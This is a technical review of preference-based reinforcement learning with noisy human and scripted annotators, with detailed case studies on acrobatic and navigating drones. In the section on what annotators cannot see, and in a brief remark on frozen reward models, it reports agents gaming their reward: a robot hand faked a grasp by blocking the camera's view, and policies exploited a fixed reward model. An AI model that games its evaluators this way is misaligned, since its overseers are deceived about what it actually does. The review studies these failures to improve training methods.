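The researchers tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal annotators, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic ones. In principle, an error rate of 10% should only roughly double the number of comparisons needed. The damage may have been greater because the reward networks are large enough to memorise individual wrong answers.

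The same error rate can do much less harm elsewhere. Ibarz and colleagues observed that human annotators made mistakes at rates of 5–10% on Atari games. Mistakes at those rates in scripted answers had little effect on most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

On the four-legged robot, the equal and skip annotators led to better results than the oracle. When two segments are almost equally good, the oracle still picks one, and training on that answer exaggerates the difference. This is a good reason to give people "equal" and "can't tell" buttons, although a script applies its thresholds far more consistently than a person would.

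### Errors on particular kinds of pairs

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested what happens when mistakes are concentrated on certain pairs. They used different rules to choose which 10% to 40% of a script's answers to reverse, then trained simulated robots on the altered answers with RIME, a method designed to filter out random mistakes.

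RIME compares each answer with the reward model's prediction, keeping answers that roughly agree and reversing those that strongly contradict it. Suppose the model gives the first flight a 95% chance of being preferred and the annotator picks the second. The loss on that answer is 3.0, high enough to suggest a mistake. If the model had given the first flight a 52% chance, the loss would be only 0.73, too low to distinguish the mistake from a correct answer.

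Random mistakes affect easy pairs as well as hard ones, so RIME can detect many of them. It does much worse when the mistakes fall on pairs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain. The table shows average final returns with 30% of answers reversed.

| Which answers are wrong | Two-legged runner | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 473 | 363 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 381 | 517 | 214 |
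| Pairs with very different motor torques | 440 | 625 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 182 | 498 | 195 |
| Similar pairs the model is also unsure about | 295 | 369 | 156 |

All of these patterns did more harm than random mistakes on the runner and the four-legged robot, but none did on the walker. Each figure is an average of five runs whose returns often differed by more than 100, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. The contrast was greatest on the runner with 40% wrong answers, where the return was 309 with random mistakes and 2 with mistakes on the least certain pairs.

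Mistakes about similar movements were often easier to handle than the other error patterns. Li and colleagues point out that similar movements usually earn similar rewards, so misranking them does little damage. They also suspect that torque errors became easier to filter at high error rates because the affected pairs shared an obvious feature.

The test of uncertain pairs is harsher than real life in one respect, because the script reverses every answer below a certain margin, whereas a person who can't tell two flights apart will guess and be right about half the time. The script also selects pairs by the reward model's uncertainty, and a person may find different pairs difficult.

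Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three methods that have no filter: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. They report that RIME was the best method in 6% of cases on the runner, 37% on the walker and 44% on the four-legged robot. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME was a poor choice on the runner but did better than chance on the other two robots. SURF often did worst, possibly because it uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, which multiplies any mistakes the model has learned.

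### When people contradict the benchmark's reward

All of these experiments start from a known reward and add mistakes. What counts as a mistake is less clear with human annotators. Yang and colleagues found that the human answers for their two pen-turning datasets contradicted the benchmark's reward in 60% of cases on one dataset and 55% on the other.

An annotator who guesses is wrong half the time. One who is consistently wrong more often than that must be responding to something in the clips, and reversing all their answers would make them more accurate than guessing. The most likely explanation is that people were judging something other than the reward. For example, they might prefer a controlled movement to a hasty one that brings the pen closer to its target.

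However, each dataset has only 100 comparisons. With random guessing, there would be about a 3% chance of contradicting the reward at least 60 times, and about an 18% chance of doing so at least 55 times. The 60% figure therefore suggests a systematic difference, while 55% is compatible with guessing.

Yang and colleagues call the contradictions noise and conclude that label quality limits their method on these tasks. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, they reversed a random share of the scripted answers, and every preference-based method got worse as that share approached 50%. Yet policies trained on the pen answers scored well, so the preferences may have contributed little. If they contributed nothing, training on the same answers in shuffled order would give the same scores.

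*Preference Transformer* (2023) provides better evidence that people judge things a reward function leaves out. It compared scripted answers with those of its own researchers and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In a maze, the researchers considered which way a robot was heading, while the script only added up rewards. They also used 300 human comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do double backflips. A reward model that scored each step separately failed at this, because whether a flip is the second one depends on what came before.

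Scripted answers can make a method look better or worse than it would with people. In *Preference Transformer*, simpler reward models did better with scripted answers on some easy tasks. But An and colleagues found that one combination of reward model and offline learning algorithm did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones. They warn against treating scripted and human answers as interchangeable.

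How closely people match a reward also depends on what they are asked to judge. The 87% agreement that Mu and colleagues reached came from judgements that followed written instructions based on the reward. In the acrobatic drone study covered next, people's choices agreed with a hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time. Agreement that low may be due more to flaws in the reward than to errors in people's judgements.

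### What annotators cannot see

Careful, consistent annotators can also be wrong because the video leaves something out. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the annotators rewarded this. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

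More comparisons from the same camera would have made things worse, because each one would have rewarded the trick again. A second camera angle would probably have exposed it.

Some quantities aren't visible from any angle. Two drones can follow the same path through a gap while one overheats its motors or drains its battery with rapid corrections. Li and colleagues include motor torque in their tests on the assumption that large differences in torque make movements look unstable and mislead annotators. The opposite case, where a flight looks smooth while the motors work far too hard, may matter more for a drone. The flight controller can often measure or estimate these quantities, so it seems better to penalise them with a hand-written reward term, or at least display them beside the clip, than to rely on people to infer them.

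### Filters and robust losses

RIME's filter is one way to deal with wrong answers. Another is TREND, a 2025 method that trains three reward models, which select reliable answers for each other. According to Li and colleagues, RIME performs well when up to 30% of answers are random mistakes and TREND when up to 40% are, but TREND also needs demonstrations. They couldn't test TREND on their own error patterns because its code was not public.

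Another approach limits how much any single answer can influence training. The usual loss, $-\log P$, has no upper limit, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's answer. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes mean absolute error as better suited to noisy labels. This loss is $1-P$, so an answer that the model gave a 5% chance adds 0.95 to the loss instead of 3.0, and no answer can add more than 1. But a correct answer that the model gave a low probability also has less influence.

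Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, go further and let the policy ignore some answers altogether. They adapt DPO to diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several steps. In simplified form, with one term per comparison, their loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i - (1-\gamma)N\Big),$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the policy implies for answer $i$, and $\gamma$ is now an estimate of the largest share of answers that could be wrong. With 100 answers and $\gamma = 0.2$, the loss is only 0.007 once the probabilities add up to 85. The policy then gains almost nothing by fitting the remaining answers.

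They tested this on a robot arm that could pass obstacles on either side. A program constructed comparisons that favoured passing on the left, then reversed some of them at random. Before training on these comparisons, the arm reached the finish line without a collision 78% of the time. The table shows the rates after training.

| Method | No wrong answers | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
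| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| CPO | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| IPO | 65% | 49% | 69% |
| SimPO | 43% | 10% | 27% |

The three competing methods are variants of DPO, and all made the policy worse even when every answer was correct, so they are weak baselines. Ordinary DPO, with the other settings unchanged, was a fairer comparison. It matched RoDiF when every answer was correct and fell behind as the share of wrong answers grew. On a harder task, stacking blocks in a preferred order, RoDiF raised the share of runs that followed that order from 26% to 52% when every answer was correct and to 41% when 30% were wrong.

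RoDiF had two advantages that a real project would lack. On the obstacle task, Vatsa and colleagues chose $\gamma$ knowing how many answers were wrong. They also paired every preferred trajectory with every rejected one before reversing pairs at random. With ten of each and 30% of the pairs reversed, a preferred trajectory still wins about seven of its ten comparisons. A person who misjudges a flight will probably misjudge it in most of its comparisons, leaving no majority of correct answers to rely on.

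In the B-Pref experiments, label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values, didn't help with wrong answers. Learning how the robot moves before learning from preferences may help more. Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, takes this approach. On the four-legged robot, its performance declined only gradually as random mistakes increased, and with 20% wrong answers it still beat every competing method.

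### Asking several people

A team could also show each pair to three people and take the majority answer. If each person is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But by the calculation in the previous section, finding one of 1,000 behaviours this way takes at least 58 answers, compared with 36 when each person sees a different pair. Asking several people about the same pair is still useful for estimating how often people disagree.

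A majority vote doesn't correct errors that people share. If a misleading camera angle makes each person wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three people is wrong 65% of the time.

Pooling also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. In the *RIME* (2024) experiment with human annotators, the researchers avoided that assumption by training separate agents on each person's answers. Five people each spent about 20 minutes answering questions, without knowing which of two methods had produced the questions.

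Training a separate agent for each user becomes impractical when there are many users and each gives only a few answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward model per group. It alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their answers and refitting each model, mainly to its own group. Users outside the group keep a little weight so that the model for a small group doesn't overfit.

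The researchers tested PREC with 30 scripted users that gave different weights to qualities such as stability, energy use and regular movement. Each user labelled 50 or 100 single clips as good or bad, rather than comparing pairs. With three or five groups of users, each sharing a policy, PREC satisfied users better on average than one policy for everyone or 30 individual ones. It also did better for the least satisfied 30%. These results largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. A drone company using PREC would have three or five policies to test for safety instead of one per customer.

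An accurate reward model for each user does not always lead to behaviour that satisfies that user. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave 100 scripted users different target speeds, and in some tests a preferred height or energy use as well. They fitted a reward model to each user's pairwise comparisons until it was at least 90% accurate. When users cared only about speed, ordinary training on a two-legged runner achieved an average satisfaction of 0.35 out of 1. For some users who wanted fast running, satisfaction was close to zero, even with much longer training.

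Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, raised the average to 0.51 by starting each user's training from a policy already learned for someone else. A drone that already flies at 5 m/s for one customer is a better starting point for learning to fly at 8 m/s than an untrained drone. Mistakes in the comparisons lowered the result of ordinary training only from 0.35 to 0.32 and didn't lower CurriPO's. But the researchers required the reward model to be 90% accurate against error-free answers, so these results show little about what happens when mistakes ruin the reward model.

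### Vision-language models as annotators

Vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, could make far more comparisons than people. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from early 2025, to compare images from two simulated tasks. The table shows how often their answers contradicted the true reward.

| Model size (parameters) | Balancing a pole | Robot arm pushing a ball into a goal |
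|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | 29.6% |

The largest model was almost perfect when it only had to compare the angle of a pole. Judging the distance between a ball and a goal in three dimensions was much harder, and the goal sometimes hid the ball. None of the three models' answers led to a policy that solved the ball task. Current models are much stronger, so these error rates are probably out of date.

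Most of the mistakes were about similar images. This may explain why the agent still learned to balance the pole reasonably well from the smallest model's answers. Its return was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of mistakes was made at random. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the agent did worse from the model's answers (−158) than from random mistakes (−22), but the larger models had only one run each.

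Those figures measure agreement with a reward, not with people. *PRIMT* (2025) compared models' answers with those of human experts and found that vision-language models generally agreed with the experts more often when the two clips looked more different. Language models given only a text description of the movement did better when the clips differed more over time, but they could miss physical contact and precise alignment. Combining the two kinds of model might therefore help, but both are least reliable on the close pairs that people also find difficult.

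*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to rank finished policies by comparing pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair show the same task from the same starting position, and the program randomises their order. The model describes each video, covering smoothness, progress and visible contact, then compares the two descriptions. A Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a ranking. Wang and colleagues report that the vision-language model's preferences agree with human ones.

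Ranking policies requires less accurate judgements than training one, because each policy's position depends on many comparisons. Three of the six policies tested succeeded in more than half of their simulated runs and the other three in about 5% or fewer, so much of the ranking was easy. Training a drone would require the model to distinguish between flights by the same policy, which are often much more alike.

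## Acrobatic drone flight learned from comparisons

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated robots, but Merk and colleagues at the University of Zurich tested the method on a real drone. The task was a powerloop, a vertical circle with the drone upside down at the top. They trained policies in simulation with 1,000 comparisons from either a script or one person, and the policies then flew the manoeuvre on a small quadrotor.

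Merk, Geles and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in August 2025 as *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*. The 2026 revisions drop "Human" from the title, which fits the results better because all the scores come from scripted answers.

### Four rotors and four commands

A quadrotor has four propellers that all push in the same direction relative to its body, so it cannot push itself sideways. To fly forwards, it tilts until part of its thrust points forwards, and to brake, it tilts back. It tilts by running the propellers on one side faster than those on the other. Two propellers spin clockwise and two anticlockwise, and the drone turns about its vertical axis by speeding up one pair while slowing the other.

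Merk and colleagues have the policy choose the total thrust and the rates of roll, pitch and yaw, rather than the thrust of each propeller. A simple controller on the drone measures the actual rotation and adjusts the motors to match. Professional pilots also prefer these commands.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, tested how much the choice of commands matters. They trained policies with PPO in simulation to follow a given flight path. For tests outside the training simulator, they varied the simulated drone's mass and inertia by up to 30% during training so that the policy could not rely on exact values. The table shows the average distance from the path on race courses, in centimetres.

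| Commands | Training simulator | More realistic simulator with a 20 ms delay | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust of each propeller | 9 | crashed | not flown |
| Total thrust and rotation rates | 12 | 15 | 53 |
| Velocities, carried out by a conventional controller | 198 | 177 | 201 |

Policies that controlled each propeller were the most accurate when the simulator was exactly right, but they crashed when it was slightly wrong. The researchers didn't fly them on the real drone because its communication delay was 60 ms. When a policy commands rotation rates instead, the onboard controller corrects many of the simulator's errors before they build up. Velocity commands transferred well too, but they were far too coarse for racing.

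The real drone still strayed 53 cm from its path on average, enough to hit the frame of a narrow gap. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the error to effects missing from the simulator, such as changing battery voltage and uneven weight distribution.

### What a powerloop requires

A drone flying in a circle has to accelerate towards the centre at $v^2/r$, where $v$ is its speed and $r$ the radius. At the top of a vertical loop, gravity already pulls it towards the centre at 9.81 m/s². Below $v=\sqrt{rg}$, which is 3.8 m/s for a radius of 1.5 m, the drone needs less acceleration than that, so it stays upright and pushes itself upwards. Above that speed it needs more, so it has to turn upside down and push itself towards the ground. At exactly that speed it needs no thrust at the top, so the physics doesn't determine which way it should point.

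*Deep Drone Acrobatics* (Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by keeping the speed at least 10% above the changeover. The drone accelerated to 4.5 m/s over 4 metres and then entered a loop with a radius of 1.5 m. Holding that speed requires a thrust of 2.4 times the drone's weight at the bottom and 0.4 times at the top, about a second later.

Their policy learned by imitating a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path in simulation. On a real drone with only onboard sensors, it completed all 10 powerloops in the test. Drones could already fly this manoeuvre without learning from preferences, but somebody had to specify the path first. The Zurich study tests whether a person can train a drone to fly a good loop by watching clips and choosing between them.

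### The hand-written reward

Merk and colleagues also wrote a shaped reward, which they used to train a baseline policy and to generate the scripted answers. In simplified notation, it is

$$r = 0.5\,v_{\text{circle}} - 3\,d_{\text{plane}} - p_{\text{commands}}.$$

Here $v_{\text{circle}}$ is the drone's speed in the direction of the target circle, capped at a maximum, and $d_{\text{plane}}$ is its distance from the vertical plane that contains the circle. The last term penalises rapid fluctuations in the commands, to protect the hardware. If the cap is at least 4 m/s, a drone circling at 4 m/s receives a reward of 2 per step from the speed term, and drifting 67 cm out of the plane cancels it.

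None of these terms measures how far the drone is from the circle, so a loop twice as wide can score as well at the same speed. The reward also has no term for being upside down. A drone that circles slowly and stays upright only earns a lower reward, although a person looking for a powerloop would presumably reject it.

### REC's Gaussian preference formula

Merk and colleagues start from Preference PPO, the PPO version of the 2017 loop, with PEBBLE's exploration stage before the first preference queries. They change three parts of it and call the result Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC).

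The reward model is an ensemble of five networks. At each step, REC uses both the average of their predictions, $\bar r_t$, and the standard deviation, $s_t$. It treats the reward at each step as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread. Assuming that the steps are independent, the total for a clip $\tau$ is also Gaussian, with

$$\mu(\tau)=\sum_t \bar r_t, \qquad \sigma(\tau)^2=\sum_t s_t^2.$$

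The probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is then the probability that a draw from its distribution exceeds a draw from clip 2's:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(\tau_1)-\mu(\tau_2)}{\sqrt{\sigma(\tau_1)^2+\sigma(\tau_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$.

Suppose the two means differ by 1. If both clips have a spread of 1, the probability that the annotator picks the clip with the higher mean is 0.76, close to the Bradley-Terry model's 0.73. If both have a spread of 3, it falls to 0.59. The loss from a surprising answer is therefore smaller when the networks disagree. If the annotator picks the clip with the lower mean, the loss is 1.43 with the small spreads and 0.90 with the large ones.

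Multiplying every network's output by ten multiplies both the difference and the spreads by ten, so the probability stays the same. The comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the scale of the reward. REC sets the scale with an extra loss term, $(\bar s - 0.05)^2$, which keeps the average spread per step, $\bar s$, close to 0.05.

Merk and colleagues give a different reason for this term. They argue that without it, the networks could become identical, which would bring back the Bradley-Terry model. But the resulting probabilities would be more extreme than Bradley-Terry's, because with no spread, the formula gives the clip with the higher mean a probability of 1, however small its lead.

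The assumption that steps are independent is doubtful, because a network that overrates upside-down flight will overrate it at every upside-down step. Each clip lasts 1.25 seconds, or about 62 steps at the 50 commands per second used on the real drone. With a spread of 0.05 per step, independent errors give the whole clip a spread of about 0.4, and a difference of 1 between the means becomes a probability of 0.96. If the errors were the same throughout the clip, its spread would be 3.1 and the probability only 0.59. The actual spread is probably between these two values, in which case REC's probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than its networks' disagreement justifies.

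The formula also doesn't account for the annotator's uncertainty. Five networks can all rate one loop as slightly faster when a person can't see any difference.

### The exploration bonus and the reset

When PPO trains the policy, REC adds a random bonus to the average predicted reward at each step. The bonus is the absolute value of a number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_t$. If the five networks predict 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the average prediction is 1 and the bonus averages about 0.56. If all five predictions are the same, there is no bonus. The bonus steers the drone towards manoeuvres on which the networks disagree, and clips of those manoeuvres can then go to the annotator.

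The third change keeps the networks different from one another. Before each round of reward training, REC tests every network on the newest answers and resets the worst one to new random weights. This addresses the loss of variety that Driss and colleagues saw in their ensemble.

The policy trains for 30 million steps, which would take about 167 hours on a real drone. A fifth of the comparisons come at the start. The published settings list ten rounds of questions and an interval of 400,000 steps between rounds of reward training. If the questions follow that interval, they end after about 4 million steps, and the reward model stays fixed for the rest of training. That would be a concern because Ibarz and colleagues found that policies exploited a frozen reward model.

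### Results with scripted answers

The table shows the best evaluation score reached during training, averaged over three seeds, with the standard deviation. Each row below Preference PPO adds one component to the row above. The walker is the simulated two-legged robot from earlier sections.

| Method | Drone powerloop | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the shaped reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
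| Preference PPO | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| + Gaussian preference formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| + exploration bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| + resetting the worst network (full REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |

In the main result, REC reached 88.4% of the shaped reward's score on the powerloop, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. With three seeds each, this is weak evidence that REC is better. The average scores differ by about 144 points, with a standard error of about 102, so chance could easily explain the difference.

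Even the policies trained directly on the shaped reward varied widely. Agents often fail to get beyond an initial half-flip, according to Merk and colleagues. One agent that never learns the full loop greatly lowers an average over three seeds, so these scores may mostly reflect how many agents learned it. REC's smaller standard deviation is encouraging, but three seeds are too few to estimate it well.

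In their discussion, Merk and colleagues credit the Gaussian formula and the exploration bonus with the largest individual gains, and say that resetting mainly makes training more consistent. This fits the walker results, where the formula added 58 points, the bonus added 52 and resetting lowered the score by 14. It doesn't fit the drone results, where the bonus lowered the score by 127 points and resetting raised it by 229.

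The bonus may only work if resetting keeps the networks' disagreement meaningful. The version with the bonus but no resetting may also have had unlucky seeds. A run with resetting but no bonus would have helped settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

Both percentages come from a scripted annotator that never makes a mistake, so they measure how well each method recovers a known reward from 1,000 correct answers. The researchers also used the shaped reward to find each run's best moment, which a team without a reward function couldn't do.

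### From simulation to a 220-gram drone

The real drone weighed 220 grams and could produce thrust of 6.5 times its weight. The policy sent it 50 commands a second, based on the drone's position, velocity, orientation, rotation rates and previous command, without camera images. The policy had no further training on the real drone, which is known as zero-shot transfer.

The researchers flew policies trained in four ways: with the shaped reward, with Preference PPO, with REC using scripted answers, and with REC using human answers. All four flew continuous powerloops, so a policy learned from comparisons can transfer to a real aircraft. The flights don't show that REC is better than Preference PPO, because both succeeded. For the three policies trained without human answers, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest score, so a method with a poor average needed only one good run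 to supply a policy for the flight.

Merk and colleagues show the flights in long-exposure photographs but give no success rates. Readers therefore cannot tell whether one policy flew more reliably than another, or whether any would match the success rate of 10 out of 10 that Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2020.

The simulator and the choice of commands probably contributed more to the successful transfer than the comparisons did. The simulator included aerodynamic corrections based on flight data, and the policies used the commands that had transferred best in the 2022 benchmark.

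Other recent work extends agile drone flight in ways that could be combined with preference-based learning. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University trained policies in simulation that steer a real quadrotor through narrow gaps using onboard vision. One policy could follow and fly through a moving gap, although it had never trained on moving gaps.

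Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, started with a cautious policy and kept adapting it during real flight. The drone's peak speed rose from 1.9 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flying. A reward model learned from comparisons might guide this kind of adaptation, since the model needs only the drone's state and commands. But it would be scoring real flights having learned only from simulated ones.

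### One person's answers

For the human run, Merk and colleagues replaced the script with a person who watched pairs of simulated clips. The person saw 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for 64, which the program discarded and replaced. The remaining 1,000 answers included 76 ties. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair. The clips total only 44 minutes, so the person probably spent much of the session waiting for the policy to train.

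The annotator had also designed the shaped reward, and chose which checkpoint of the policy to fly. The success of this run therefore depended on an expert's choice of checkpoint as well as on the 1,000 comparisons. Merk and colleagues suggest that preferences let non-experts teach a drone new skills, which may be true, but they didn't test it with a non-expert.

The results include no score for the policy trained on human answers. The shaped reward would have been a poor measure of it, since the human answers were meant to capture what that reward leaves out. A better test would have been to show independent viewers videos of this policy and the one trained on the shaped reward, without telling them which was which.

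The researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure-eight, made of two connected powerloops, from human preferences alone. They kept all the settings from the powerloop, and the policy flew the figure on the real drone. Although this is a single demonstration of one manoeuvre, it is the most persuasive result in the study because it involved no hand-written reward. Such a reward would have had to describe both loops and how the drone should switch between them.

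### What the 60.7% agreement means

The researchers compared the person's 1,000 answers with the answers that the shaped reward would have given:

| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward was higher for clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward was higher for clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. The range is roughly 58% to 64% when accounting only for sampling error, which is clearly but not much better than guessing.

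Merk and colleagues conclude, reasonably, that hand-written rewards miss qualities that people notice, such as smoothness, timing and the overall look of a manoeuvre. The annotator knew the task and the reward better than anyone, so inexperience can't explain the disagreement. The reward also has no term for the size or roundness of the loop, which a viewer would notice immediately. And the annotator's answers produced a policy that flies powerloops, which would be surprising if two in five of those answers were simply mistakes.

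But the figure also depends on which pairs the person saw. According to the published settings, the program chose half of the pairs at random and half because the five networks disagreed about them. An earlier 2026 revision describes a different mix, in which a third of the pairs match new flights against older ones, but its list of settings gives the same half-and-half split. Pairs on which the networks disagree tend to be closer and harder to judge, so agreement on random pairs alone might well be higher. The paper doesn't report agreement for the two halves separately.

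*DAPPER* (2025) describes a method for choosing pairs that people can tell apart, and reports a test of how well people judge similar pairs. The researchers fixed a target behaviour, so every pair had a correct answer. People called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time even on similar pairs, and always right once the difference was large enough. The drone annotator answered "tie" or "I can't tell" for only 13% of pairs, so some of the other answers may have been guesses.

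The table also suggests a slight bias towards the first clip, unless the program ordered the clips in some systematic way. Leaving out ties, the person chose clip 1 in 519 of 924 cases, or 56%. If the clips appeared in random order, an imbalance that large would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 times. The person also agreed with the reward more often when it favoured clip 1 (66%) than when it favoured clip 2 (55%).

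A bias of this size would not explain much of the disagreement. If the annotator had picked clip 1 automatically in 12% of cases, agreement on the rest would still be only about 62%. Showing some pairs twice, with the clips swapped, would have revealed both this bias and the annotator's consistency. Without that check, flaws in the reward are hard to separate from inconsistency in the annotator. The 60.7% also comes from one person and one reward function, so it is weak evidence about hand-written rewards in general.

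The shaped reward also includes a penalty on rapidly fluctuating commands to protect the hardware, and the person may not have been able to see those fluctuations in a rendered clip. Merk and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that a loop's apparent quality changes with the camera angle. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences that the script could measure but the person could not see.

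## Drone navigation from human preferences

A drone flying loops in open space only has to perform one manoeuvre, and a short clip shows most of it. A navigating drone has to reach a goal, perhaps kilometres away, without hitting anything. It also usually has to rely on a camera, whereas the Zurich policy received the drone's exact position and velocity.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a drone to navigate using people's comparisons of trajectories. In the most similar drone experiments, a person overrides single actions, a program constructs the comparisons, or a language model scores whole flights. The evidence from people comparing paths comes from ground robots.

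### What a short clip leaves out

Most clips of a competent drone contain no crash. Suppose the drone hits something once in 50 flights, each lasting a minute. Those flights make 1,500 two-second clips, one of which shows the crash. An annotator who compares 700 random pairs watches 1,400 clips and will probably see one crash or none. The reward model then has almost no data from which to learn that crashing is bad.

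Even a clip of a crash may leave out the mistake that caused it, such as an earlier turn, because the drone may be unable to stop by the time a wall fills the camera image. *AeroDPO* (Xu, Wang and Wan, 2026) therefore corrects actions taken before the crash. Its simulated drone receives camera images, a written description of a target and a rough direction. When the drone crashes, a program rewinds the simulation by one or two actions and marks the drone's action at that point as rejected. The program then computes a better action from the true distances to obstacles, and DPO trains the policy on the pair. Each pair compares two actions rather than two trajectories, and no person judges it.

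The program collected 3,855 pairs from 1,954 crashes. A vision-language model discarded almost half of the pairs, mostly because the scenes were visually ambiguous. The table shows results on maps that the drone had never seen.

| Policy | Success | Collisions | Stuck, lost or out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41% | 47% | 8% |
| AeroDPO | 49% | 36% | 10% |
| AeroDPO, correcting every part of the action | 44% | 29% | 23% |

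AeroDPO normally changes only the part of an action that caused the problem, such as the height or the heading. The version in the last row, which replaced the whole action, crashed least but often hovered until time ran out. Comparisons based only on avoiding crashes can teach a drone to stay in place, so annotators also need to see pairs that differ in progress.

In *AeroRSI*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading short-term progress can be. They returned the simulated drone to states shortly before a failure, tried several actions from each, and let the policy continue. At nearly a quarter of the states where some action worked, the action that brought the drone closest to its target within two steps eventually led to a crash or a stall. In one case, a sharp turn left the drone about 6 metres behind after two steps, but the actions that flew towards the target hit a palm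 tree. A person might have noticed the tree, which a distance measurement doesn't capture, but only if it was in view.

The full method trains the policy to imitate actions that worked out when the policy flew on. Over three rounds, it raised success from 46% to 67%, while AeroDPO reached 57% from the same starting policy. Training on the actions that looked best after two steps gave a collision rate 4.2 percentage points higher than training on the actions that worked out. Adding DPO's loss to imitation made almost no difference, and using that loss alone ruined the policy, so the gain came mainly from checking what happened after each action.

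A team using human annotators could borrow this idea by starting both clips from the same saved state and playing each one until the drone passes or hits the obstacle. The annotators' judgements would also reflect things that the benchmark's success rate doesn't measure. Many of the successful actions in *AeroRSI* were climbs over obstacles, and the median peak height of a flight rose from 10 to 36 metres. People living under the route might have preferred the drone to fly around the obstacles instead.

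### SPAR-H: treating an override as a preference

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, had a person supervise a drone as it followed a river. In their method, SPAR-H, the policy proposes an action at each step, and the person either accepts it or substitutes another. A substitution counts as a preference for the person's action over the policy's in the same state.

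SPAR-H therefore compares two actions at one moment rather than two trajectories. Single actions are usually harder to judge than clips, but the overseer stepped in only when an action was unsafe or clearly inefficient, such as swaying from side to side without moving downstream.

An override gives the algorithm more information than a comparison between two clips. In the simulator, the drone can move up or down, forwards or backwards, and left or right, and it can turn either way. Each of these four controls can also be left neutral, which makes 81 combinations. Picking one of the 80 alternatives to the agent's proposal can provide up to 6.3 bits, against one bit for a comparison. An override also identifies exactly which action the person objected to. However, the overseer has to know how to fly the drone and must watch it constantly.

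A segmentation network marks the water in the camera image, and the program reduces the result to a 16-by-16 grid. A single grid cannot show which parts of the river the drone has already visited, so a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier grids and actions. The policy and a reward model use this memory as their input instead of the raw image.

### The two losses

Write $a^h$ for the human's action and $a^a$ for the agent's. The direct loss for one override is

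$$-\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\big(\log\pi(a^h\mid s)-\log\pi(a^a\mid s)\big),$$

which is the loss of contrastive preference learning for clips that last a single step. Suppose the policy gives flying forward a probability of 0.6 and turning right 0.1. It proposes flying forward, and the overseer turns right. The predicted probability of this preference is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14, and the loss is 1.95. Once training has made the two actions equally probable, the loss is 0.69.

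This corrects the policy where the overseer intervened but has little effect elsewhere. SPAR-H therefore also fits the reward model $R$ to the same overrides:

$$-\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\big(R(s,a^h)-R(s,a^a)\big).$$

The reward model then scores the steps that the overseer left alone. For each of these, the program adds up the discounted rewards over the next several steps, subtracts the average for the flight and divides by the standard deviation. This gives an estimated advantage $A_t$, and the policy update minimises the average of

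$$\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{KL}_t\le\eta\}\Big(\mathrm{KL}_t-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\rho_t A_t\Big).$$

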